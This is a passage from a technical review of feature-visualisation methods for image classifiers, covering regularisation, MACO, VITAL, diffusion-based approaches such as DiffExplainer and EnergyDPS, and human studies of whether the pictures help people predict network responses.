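$$a(x) - \lambda_1 \lVert x \rVert^2 - \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

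where TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In one common version, it squares each difference first.

The first penalty can't remove fine texture by itself. The rows of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 both have a squared size of 3. Their total variations are 5 and 1, so the second penalty discourages the alternating pattern. But it also favours blurred edges over sharp ones, since a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 in five equal steps has a total variation of only 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. Blurring the picture after every optimisation step has a similar effect. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that such measures also suppress genuine detail, including edges. A bilateral filter, which mostly averages pixels of similar colour, keeps more of the edges.

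Jittering deals with texture by randomly shifting the picture a few pixels before each step, and often rotating, rescaling or cropping it as well. The search then maximises the average response over these changes, $\mathbb{E}_\tau[a(\tau(x))]$, where $\tau$ is a random change.

In the earlier example of a 2-by-2 filter with a stride of 2, a grid of dots appeared because each pixel always sat under the same weight. With random shifts, a pixel sits under each of the four weights equally often, so its average gradient is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½. All the pixels then brighten together, so the grid never forms.

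Jitter assumes only that a small shift shouldn't matter, and it uses no photographs. If the unit is sensitive to exact positions, the picture won't show it, which is a drawback for someone studying how an attacker could trigger the unit. Deeper networks also need more jitter. According to Fel and colleagues, Olah and colleagues used about a dozen kinds of change to get good pictures from VGG, and no number of them is enough for modern networks.

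### Searching over waves instead of pixels

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Olah and colleagues ran the search on the strengths of these waves and gave the broad ones more weight:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here $z$ holds the numbers that the search adjusts, $w$ holds the weights, $\odot$ multiplies them wave by wave, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. If $g$ is the derivative of the response with respect to a wave's strength in the image, a step of plain gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes $z$ by $\eta w g$, which changes the wave's strength by $\eta w^2 g$. For the same $g$, a wave with a tenth of the weight therefore grows a hundred times more slowly.

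This favours broad shapes at the start but doesn't exclude any image, so fine texture can still build up. Fel and colleagues made ten pictures this way for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and averaged their spectra. The pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG.

Their own method, MACO, takes away the search's freedom to add fine waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

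$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

MACO fixes the magnitudes of the image's frequencies and changes only their phases, on the grounds that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the overall magnitude of the image, which is the limit Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. The only random changes MACO needs are added noise and a crop that covers a quarter of the picture on average.

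The only outside information MACO uses is a single average spectrum, which contains no objects but still rules out some pictures. Regular stripes, for example, concentrate their strength in a few waves, so MACO can't draw a picture of only stripes, even if the unit responds most to one. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing what a network relies on, including shortcuts, may require pictures that depart from the natural spectrum.

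A test of MACO used 500 class pictures from each of three networks and measured how many of them six other networks recognised. When the pictures came from a ResNetV2, the other networks recognised 82% to 97% of those made with MACO and 20% to 64% of those made with the earlier Fourier method. When they came from a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the Fourier method.

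They also removed parts of each method in turn, using another vision transformer, FlexiViT. The table shows the class score and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a network's activations on the pictures with its activations on photographs. A lower FID means that the two sets of activations are more similar.

| Version | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO without cropping | 299.2 | 8.18 |
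| MACO without cropping or noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without random changes | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The random changes made the pictures more natural but cut the class score by more than half. However, more natural pictures don't always have lower class scores. MACO with its random changes did better than the Fourier method on both measures.

MACO can also fade out areas of the finished picture that mattered little to the search. It averages the gradients from all the steps, much like SmoothGrad, and uses the result as a transparency map. This removes some clutter with almost no extra computation, but what the viewer sees then depends on a gradient map.

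### Copying the activations of real photographs

DeepInversion and VITAL constrain the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. Many convolutional networks store the average and variance of each channel's activations from training, for a step called batch normalisation. DeepInversion raises the class score while penalising pictures whose activations differ from these stored values. Vision transformers generally don't store them, so the method doesn't work on those networks.

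VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, changes a picture so that the whole distribution of its activations is closer to that of a small set of reference photographs. The references for a class are 50 random training photographs of that class, and those for a unit inside the network are the patches of training photographs that excite the unit most. For every channel in several layers, the program sorts the activations of the picture and of each reference, then averages the references' values at each rank. It then changes the picture to bring its lowest activation closer to the lowest average, its second-lowest closer to the second-lowest average, and so on.

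This directly discourages repetition. Suppose a ladybird channel has four positions, and its sorted activations on photographs average 0, 0, 1 and 5, because a typical photograph contains one ladybird. A picture full of ladybirds might have activations of 4, 4, 5 and 5. Matching the photographs' averages would remove the ladybirds from most of the picture. But sorting discards the positions, and Görgün and colleagues report that the method struggles with objects that have complex spatial arrangements, such as an ambulance.

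The table compares the methods on ResNet50. The middle column shows how often ResNet50 assigned a picture to the intended class. The last column shows how often CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, recognised the class.

| Pictures | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
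| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |
| Real photographs | – | 69% |

Only correctly classified photographs were used. DeepInversion's result depends on making 64 pictures together. When it made them one at a time, CLIP recognised only 5% of them.

The low figures for MACO are surprising, since its search maximises the class score. Görgün and colleagues think that irrelevant content in the pictures causes the network to misclassify them. For example, ResNet50 gave one MACO picture of a Maltese dog a probability of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". In the tests by Fel and colleagues, even networks that weren't used to make the pictures recognised most of them. The two papers used different networks and software, so neither set of figures establishes how well MACO performs in general.

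CLIP's recognition rate doesn't measure how faithful a picture is to the network. For a large vision transformer, ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised 68% of the VITAL pictures and 65% of the photographs. A picture can be easier to recognise than a photograph because it shows the most typical features of a class, whether or not the network relies on them.

VITAL's objective has no term for the class score at all. The class enters only through the choice of photographs, and the program looks for an image with similar activations. A tiger appears because the references show tigers. To see how much the references matter, Görgün and colleagues contaminated them with images from outside the class:

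| Images from outside the class | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47% |

The class unit was the same in every row, and ResNet50 recognised nearly all the pictures. But their content changed enough to lower CLIP's score by 20 points.

Reference photographs also contain things that activate the network without affecting the unit, such as grass behind an animal's face. Before matching the distributions, VITAL can therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the unit, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. Görgün and colleagues use this weighting for units inside the network but not in the class comparison above. When they tried it on the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem vanished and the picture showed mainly the cap. They describe the choice for classes as a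 trade-off between pictures that people can interpret and ones that are faithful to the network's reasoning. The weighting also depends on the relevance map being right, and several relevance rules produce maps that depend little on a network's later layers.

For units inside ResNet50, the researchers compared the response to each picture with the responses to the 50 photographs that activated the unit most. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 when the picture produces a stronger response than such a photograph half the time. Across 90 units, the average was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO are supposed to maximise the response, but their pictures usually produced weaker responses than the best photographs, which suggests that their constraints made the search less effective.

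### Several pictures, or a better unit

Showing what a unit responds to takes more than one picture if it responds to several things. Olah and colleagues' diversity term rewards differences between pictures made together, and it doesn't require photographs. But the easiest way to make the pictures differ may be to vary something the unit ignores, so not every difference shows something the unit responds to.

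Multifaceted visualisation, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced in 2016, groups the photographs that excite a unit and starts a separate search from the average of each group. Görgün and colleagues similarly cluster 1,000 patches that excite a channel and run VITAL on each cluster. They found that one channel of ResNet50 responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs, and another to both mattresses and racing cars. These methods can only find things that appear in the photographs.

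Another option is to visualise something other than neurons, such as directions from a sparse autoencoder. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to picture the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, and then the six most important autoencoder directions. When they measured whether the pictures preserved what had driven the prediction, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.11 with neurons to 0.99 with autoencoder directions for a vision transformer, but fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for ResNet-50.

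The autoencoder therefore helps when a network spreads its concepts over many neurons, as transformers seem to do, and can hurt when it doesn't. It learns from the network's activations, so it adds no outside knowledge of what objects look like. But it changes what the picture describes, which is now a direction learned by the autoencoder.

### Letting another network draw

An image generator turns a short list of numbers, $z$, into a realistic image $G(z)$. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched over this list instead of the pixels:

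$$z^* = \arg\max_z\,[\,a(G(z)) - \lambda\lVert z\rVert^2\,]$$

The generator rarely produces noise or meaningless patterns, so the search mostly avoids them. The same group's *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2017) added random noise and a learned estimate of how to change an image to make it more probable, so that the search produces varied images instead of settling on one.

Fel and colleagues accept that generators give realistic pictures even for large networks, but object that nobody can separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, add that a generator can only produce the kinds of image it was trained on, so the search may miss a shortcut that the generator never learned to depict.

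DiffExplainer instead uses a text-to-image diffusion model trained on a much wider range of images. It searches for a text embedding whose images excite the unit. A text embedding is the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside the model, and the one found need not correspond to any real words. The search uses fresh noise at every step so that the embedding works for many images.

DiffExplainer's pictures sometimes reveal a shortcut the classifier has learned. For the class "padlock" in a version of ResNet-50, DiffExplainer produced a pattern of wood with no padlock. A diffusion model prompted for a padlock would normally draw one, so the wood is unlikely to come from what it learned about padlocks.

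*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches over words. A language model fills the gaps in a sentence such as "a picture of a …", a diffusion model makes an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier's response guides the next choice of words. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 generated images for each, the classifier relied on the object itself for half of the classes and on accompanying features, such as the background, for the other half.

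For classes where the classifier relied on the object, an average of 88 of DEXTER's 100 images activated the intended class, compared with 86 for images made from the class name alone. The search added little because the diffusion model could already draw the object from its name. For classes where the classifier relied on more than the object, the averages were 63 for DEXTER and 43 for the class name. Results varied greatly from class to class, but the search seems to have found something specific to the classifier in this second group.

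Carnemolla and colleagues also used DEXTER's words to train a less biased classifier. The original, trained to recognise blond hair, was only 48% accurate on the group it handled worst, because few men in its training data were blond. They used the words to find photographs from neglected groups, and gave these groups more weight when training the new classifier. Its accuracy on the worst group was 91%, similar to the 90% reached by a method that was given the groups in advance. The words must therefore have contained useful information about the bias, but this doesn't show that every detail in DEXTER's images is informative.

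Prompts work less well for units that respond to something hard to put into words. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, DEXTER's best image for one sparse-autoencoder direction produced a response of 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods. Images for that direction seemed to show wing-like shapes.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* adapts activation maximisation to the units inside image generators. It searches in the compressed representation that the generator uses instead of pixels, and adds noise to match the stage of generation. The search starts from an image made by steering, which means strengthening the chosen feature while the generator produces the image. This starting point could bias the result, because steering shows what a feature produces, whereas activation maximisation is meant to show what activates it.

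### Sampling instead of maximising

Even a perfect model of natural images doesn't make the most probable picture a typical one. Zhou and colleagues therefore stop looking for a maximum. Their method, EnergyDPS, aims to draw samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p$ is a diffusion model's distribution over images, $s(x)$ is the unit's response, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the response counts. Among all distributions with a given average response, this one stays closest to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

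For example, suppose there are only three kinds of image, with these probabilities and responses:

| Image | Probability under $p$ | Response $s$ | Probability under $q$, with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Tennis court | 0.09 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Tennis ball | 0.01 | 5 | 0.49 |

Activation maximisation would always show the ball. Samples from $q$ show the ball about half the time and the court about a fifth of the time, so a viewer can learn that the court excites the unit too. Zhou and colleagues found a somewhat similar direction, which responded most strongly to images of a tennis ball and more weakly to images of green surfaces with court-like lines.

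To draw a sample, the program does the following:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate what the image will look like without the noise.
3. Compute the unit's response to this estimate, and the derivative of the response with respect to the noisy image.
4. Remove a little noise as usual, then move the image a small step along the derivative.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

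These samples only approximate $q$. An exact method would need a correction that nobody can compute in general, so the program uses the derivative in step 3 instead. It also switches off the guidance whenever the response exceeds a preset limit.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a large vision network trained without labels. They chose 100 directions at random from a model related to the sparse autoencoder, and tuned the methods so that their pictures produced similar average responses, between 15.3 and 16.5. They scored the pictures with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality for which higher scores are better.

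| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS with a diffusion model trained only on faces | 0.48 | 6.74 |

EnergyDPS came first on both measures, though it barely beat DiffExplainer on NRQM. In a later layer, its QualiCLIP score was almost the same as MACO's (0.428 and 0.427). The comparison may also be unfair to MACO, because the paper describes its version of MACO as optimising pixels directly, whereas the published method optimises phases.

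A high score in the table shows that a picture looks good, but not that it correctly shows what excites the unit. The pictures in the last row come from a diffusion model trained only on faces, which is a poor source for directions that respond to candles, mesh or tennis balls. They still beat MACO's pictures on both measures and lost almost nothing on NRQM.

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per picture on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. In other tests, VITAL took about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a unit inside the network, and DEXTER took about ten minutes per class.

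### Which parts of the picture come from the network?

The formula for $q$ shows exactly how the prior, $p$, can add content that has nothing to do with the unit. Split an image into the part $u$ that affects the response and everything else, $v$. Since $s$ depends only on $u$,

$$q(u, v) \propto p(u)\,e^{\beta s(u)} \cdot p(v \mid u)$$

The response changes how often each $u$ appears, but for each $u$, $v$ still follows the prior. Suppose a unit responds only to the presence of black and white stripes, and 80% of the striped images under the prior show a zebra on grass. Then 80% of the striped samples will also show a zebra on grass, whatever the value of $\beta$, even though the unit ignores the grass and the animal's shape.

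Such samples correctly show what natural images that excite the unit look like, but they mislead viewers who want to know what in those images excites it. Plain activation maximisation has less of this problem because everything in its pictures either raises the unit's response or is left over from the start of the search. However, people usually can't understand these pictures.

Very different pictures can excite a unit equally, and the prior or some other goal then determines which of them a viewer sees. Zhou and colleagues gave EnergyDPS a second goal, matching a written description of a great white shark, and kept the unit's response between 16.1 and 17.7. CLIP's measure of the match rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed greatly. A stronger response therefore doesn't guarantee that more of the content comes from the unit.

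A drawback of increasing $\beta$ is that it pulls the samples away from the prior. For one direction in DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between guided and unguided images with the kernel inception distance, a relative of FID. The distance rose from 30 to 49 to 65 as the average response rose from 6 to 10 to 16, compared with 0.3 between two sets of unguided images. They accept that a prior based on natural images can still hide unnatural patterns that affect the network's responses.

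One way to test whether the grass matters is to replace it in the finished picture and measure the unit's response again. Making the picture with several priors also helps, since content that appears with only one of them probably comes from that prior. Even content that appears with all of them may come from the priors, because most collections of photographs show zebras on grass.

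## Do the pictures tell people how a network responds to ordinary images?

A picture of what activates a unit can look convincing and still leave people unable to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure how well people can predict the responses of units inside a network after seeing visualisations of those units.

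### Choosing between two photographs

Participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a channel of GoogLeNet very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. In the main comparison, the screen also showed nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. In some trials the reference images were synthetic, made with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues. In others they were ImageNet photographs. These are the percentages of correct answers:

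| Reference images | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

People who saw no reference images scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the synthetic pictures do help. The photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. Results were also similar for randomly chosen channels and channels hand-picked for their clear pictures, so the well-known examples in publications are probably not much better than the rest.

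The test may favour photographs, because the reference photographs and the two test photographs come from the same collection and are equally extreme. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how networks treat natural images, so natural images are the right test. That is a fair reply, but if all nine reference photographs show beaches, a person can still pick the beach without knowing whether the unit responds to sand, water or sky.

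### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of visualisations have argued that synthetic pictures should show what a unit responds to better than photographs can. Photographs of dogs' faces nearly always contain dogs' eyes, so they can't show whether a unit responds to the face or the eyes. A picture that activation maximisation builds from nothing should contain only what raises the unit's response.

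Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a plain colour. In one copy, they placed the square where it left the response as low as possible, and in the other, where it left the response as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Fifty people, recruited online, took part in each of five conditions:

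| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic pictures | 68% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthetic pictures, or nine photographs blurred outside one important patch | 66–67% |

The score without reference images was significantly lower than the others, but the difference was small. The other scores did not differ significantly from one another. A rule that ignores the unit and picks the copy whose main object is less hidden gets 63%, as does a rule that picks the copy where the square covers the plainer area.

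The task may be too hard to reveal differences between the types of reference image. For most units, people did only slightly better than chance, and the two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. A square of fixed size may also miss the part of the photograph that drives the unit, or cover much more than that part. The experiment still counts against the claim that synthetic pictures give people a better understanding than photographs do of what causes a unit to respond, since they gave no measurable advantage on a task designed to test this. But it doesn't show that the two are equally informative in general.

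### Nine networks

GoogLeNet is small by current standards, and larger networks might have units that are easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, the largest of which has 13 times as many learned numbers as GoogLeNet. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units.

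People scored about 80% for every network when the reference images were photographs. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Photographs helped more than synthetic pictures for every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers did not use the existing method for visualising vision transformers because they found one of its steps hard to justify.

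Synthetic pictures tended to be less helpful for networks that classified photographs more accurately. The method for making the pictures may be partly responsible, because researchers had developed its settings mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel automatically adjusted the most important settings for each network, but could not revisit all of them. Pictures from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist altered images were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, though still far less helpful than photographs. The improvement may have come from the search finding fewer meaningless patterns to exploit.

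These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one test photograph activates the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. Scores fell sharply when the photographs were less extreme. Most photographs a network processes are not extreme for a given unit, so a score of 80% overstates how well people can predict the unit's response to ordinary images.

### Do newer visualisations help more?

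The synthetic pictures in these experiments came from the Fourier method. Fel and colleagues used a version of the covering task to test MACO, which searches only over the phases of an image's waves. They analysed answers from 174 people about 19 classes in three networks. Each person saw Fourier pictures, MACO pictures, MACO pictures partly faded by a transparency map, or no pictures.

The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with plain MACO pictures as with no pictures, and about twice as high with faded ones. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without pictures would be right 79% of the time with the plain pictures and 75% with the faded ones. The difference between the two was not significant, so fading did not clearly help. The Fourier pictures were not significantly better than no pictures.

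This is good evidence that people can use MACO pictures more easily than Fourier pictures, but weaker evidence that they learn how the network works. All the units were class scores, for classes such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot. Someone who recognises a peacock in a MACO picture can guess that covering the peacock in an ordinary image will lower the score, without knowing which features the network uses to identify it.

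The placement of the squares also matters a great deal. In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed one square where it left the class score highest, as in the 2021 experiment. The square often landed on the background, and people who saw no pictures were right 83% of the time. For the main study, they moved that square to another object or another part of the same object.

Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL, which imitates the activations of real photographs. In the first, 58 people did three things:

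- They rated from 1 to 5 how well pictures matched the name of a class.
- They rated how well pictures of units inside the network matched the patches of photographs that most activated those units.
- They described pictures in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name.

VITAL received many more high ratings than the other methods. The median similarity between people's descriptions and the class names was also more than 0.2 higher for VITAL. VITAL's pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but none of these tasks tested whether people could predict what the network would do. The second task also favours VITAL, because VITAL makes its pictures by imitating the activations of such patches.

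The second study gave 42 people a covering task. For class scores, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier method. These percentages match 42, 39 and 38 correct answers out of 42, so VITAL's lead over MACO may be a difference of only three answers. For units inside the network, the figures were 95% for VITAL, 89% for MACO and 87% for the Fourier method. The study had no group without pictures, and if its trials were as easy as those in the MACO pilot, people could have got most of them right without seeing any.

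Neither MACO nor VITAL faced the comparison that the Fourier method had lost, because neither team included a group that saw only photographs.

### Passing the test by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, pointed out a flaw in the two-photograph task, which is that people can pass it without knowing what a unit responds to. For example, if the weak reference images show corn and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, they can tell that the other photograph is the answer.

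To measure the effect, they reran trials from the nine-network study, replacing only the strong reference photographs with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These should reveal almost nothing about what excites the unit, so people who relied on the strong photographs should have scored 50%. Instead, participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 people).

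This can change which network seems easier to understand. In the earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses their order, with ResNet-50 at 23 points and the transformer at about 26. This is only a rough correction, since people may rely less on elimination when the strong images are informative.

The flaw probably doesn't overturn the finding that photographs help more than synthetic pictures. When Borowski and colleagues showed only a single strong image, people had no weak images to use for elimination, and photographs still led by 73% to 64%. With nine strong and nine weak images, the lead grew to 19 points. Some of that growth may come from elimination, because the common features of weak photographs may be easier to recognise than those of weak synthetic pictures.

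### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between photographs with two tasks that participants couldn't solve by elimination. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six vision transformers and chose directions that mattered to the network's predictions. For each direction, participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. Participants then either clicked where they expected the direction to be active in a new photograph or wrote a short description of what it represented.

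A heatmap of the new photograph determined the score for each click. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the fraction with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click on a heatmap pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of all the pixels scores 0.75. Random clicks on this heatmap would average only 0.4, although the researchers call 0.5 the chance level. They would average 0.5 only if half the pixels were below average.

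The researchers scored descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the most active parts of the nine photographs. It averages 0.19 when the description belongs to a different direction. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same direction.

The results come from about 13,400 answers given by 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All except ViT-S are similar in size. Click scores are out of 100, and confidence is rated from 1 to 5.

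| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four networks trained without class labels all did worse than ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2 even though it had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement, so confidence is a poor sign that someone understands a direction.

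Networks whose directions were active in small, well-defined areas tended to get higher click scores (the correlation was 0.91). This makes sense, because a small area gives people something definite to look at. But there were only six networks, and the researchers measured the size of the areas with the same kind of heatmap they used to score the clicks.

The click task also assumes that the heatmaps are right. They come from RISE, a feature-importance method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the response changes. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, the networks ranked in a broadly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.71). With only six networks, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance.

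The study compares networks and can't show what the synthetic pictures contributed, because every participant saw the MACO picture together with the photographs and their heatmaps. A participant could have ignored the picture and relied on the highlighted parts of the photographs. To find out whether the picture adds anything, researchers would have to repeat the tasks without it for some participants.

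### Does the network process a visualisation like a photograph?

Even if people could use a picture, it might not reflect how the network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks designed to send visualisations and photographs along different internal routes, then checked whether something similar happens in an ordinary network. They reasoned that if a picture explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do.

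They used Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, and made pictures of its class scores with the Fourier method. For each layer, they did the following:

1. Record the activations produced by the visualisation of a class and by photographs.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the activations for the visualisation and those for photographs of the same class. Call the average $\rho_{\text{vis}}$.
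3. Do the same for pairs of photographs from the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$, and for pairs from different classes, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$.
4. Rescale the result:

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

The value is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of unrelated classes do. For example, if the correlation is 0.32 between the visualisation and photographs of its class, 0.50 between photographs of the same class and 0.30 between photographs of different classes, the value is 0.1.

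The values were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. In the first two thirds, a picture of a cat and photographs of pizza produced activations that were about equally similar to those for cat photographs. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a picture may differ from photographs in low-level details such as texture. But Olah and colleagues had described many of the layers with low values as responding to parts of objects and complex concepts, and a good picture of a cat should share those parts and concepts with photographs of cats.

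The evidence supports a somewhat narrower conclusion, because the check compares whole layers, including units that do not affect the class score. Photographs of cats also have sofas and lawns in common, and a picture that correctly left these out would score lower on similarity.

The zero point is also high, because any two photographs have something in common simply by being photographs, and visualisations may lack it. Suppose a cat visualisation has a correlation of 0.30 with cat photographs and 0.15 with pizza photographs, while cat and pizza photographs have a correlation of 0.30 with each other. The check gives 0, even though the network's response to the visualisation is closer to its response to cats than to pizzas. Comparing each visualisation with photographs of other classes too would separate its resemblance to its own class from its resemblance to photographs in general.

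The check shows that this network processes Fourier pictures very differently from photographs when it computes the class score. A researcher who traces which intermediate units a cat picture activates therefore can't assume that the same units matter for photographs of cats. The picture may still accurately show what raises the class score. Geirhos and colleagues also warn against reading too much into a good result, since two images can produce similar activations in a late layer even if earlier layers processed them differently.

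The check covered one network and one method, and newer methods might do better. The papers that introduced MACO and VITAL report related measurements instead. Fel and colleagues measured how far a picture's activations in intermediate layers are from those of the nearest photographs of its class. MACO's pictures were closer than the Fourier method's for all three networks tested (for ResNetV2, the distances were 1,248 and 1,837). But without a comparison with unrelated photographs, these distances don't show whether MACO's pictures are close enough.

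Görgün and colleagues plotted the activations of pictures and photographs of five dog breeds in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while the Fourier pictures clustered together, far from all the photographs. The plot didn't cover earlier layers, where the Fourier pictures had done worst in the check on Inception-V1. VITAL's search also directly rewards activations like those of photographs, so a good result would partly confirm that the search had worked. DeepInversion's pictures also fell among photographs of the right breed, even though people found it hard to see a dog in them, so a picture can produce activations like those of photographs without being understandable to people.

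*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a photograph instead of noise. The result resembles both the photograph and whatever the unit responds to. The paper reports that the network processes these pictures along a similar route to natural images. That is encouraging, but a picture that keeps most of a photograph should activate many of the same units as the photograph, whatever the search adds.

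### Showing photographs instead

The human studies suggest a simple alternative, which is to show people the photographs that activate a unit most. These need no search and no assumptions about what pictures should look like. They are also the kind of image the network processes in ordinary use, though they can still mislead people.

Photographs can't separate things that usually occur together, such as a zebra's stripes and the grass it stands on. The 2021 experiment tried to solve this with blurred photographs that pointed to the part that mattered, but they helped no more than ordinary photographs.

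The strongest examples also hide weaker responses. If a unit responds to cats and slightly less strongly to cars, all nine examples may show cats, just as a single visualisation would. But with photographs, this is easy to correct by also showing some that activate the unit less strongly.

The collection of images also affects what people see. A unit that detects a hospital's tag on X-rays will seem to detect something else if none of the X-rays in the collection has a tag. Activation maximisation could in principle reveal the tag, as well as unnatural patterns that ordinary photographs never contain.

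Someone who wants to deceive viewers can also manipulate which photographs appear as a unit's strongest examples, according to work by Nanfack and colleagues that Geirhos and colleagues cite. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend showing photographs alongside visualisations, as do Olah and colleagues. In the 2021 experiment, however, people who saw a mixture of the two did no better than people who saw only one kind.

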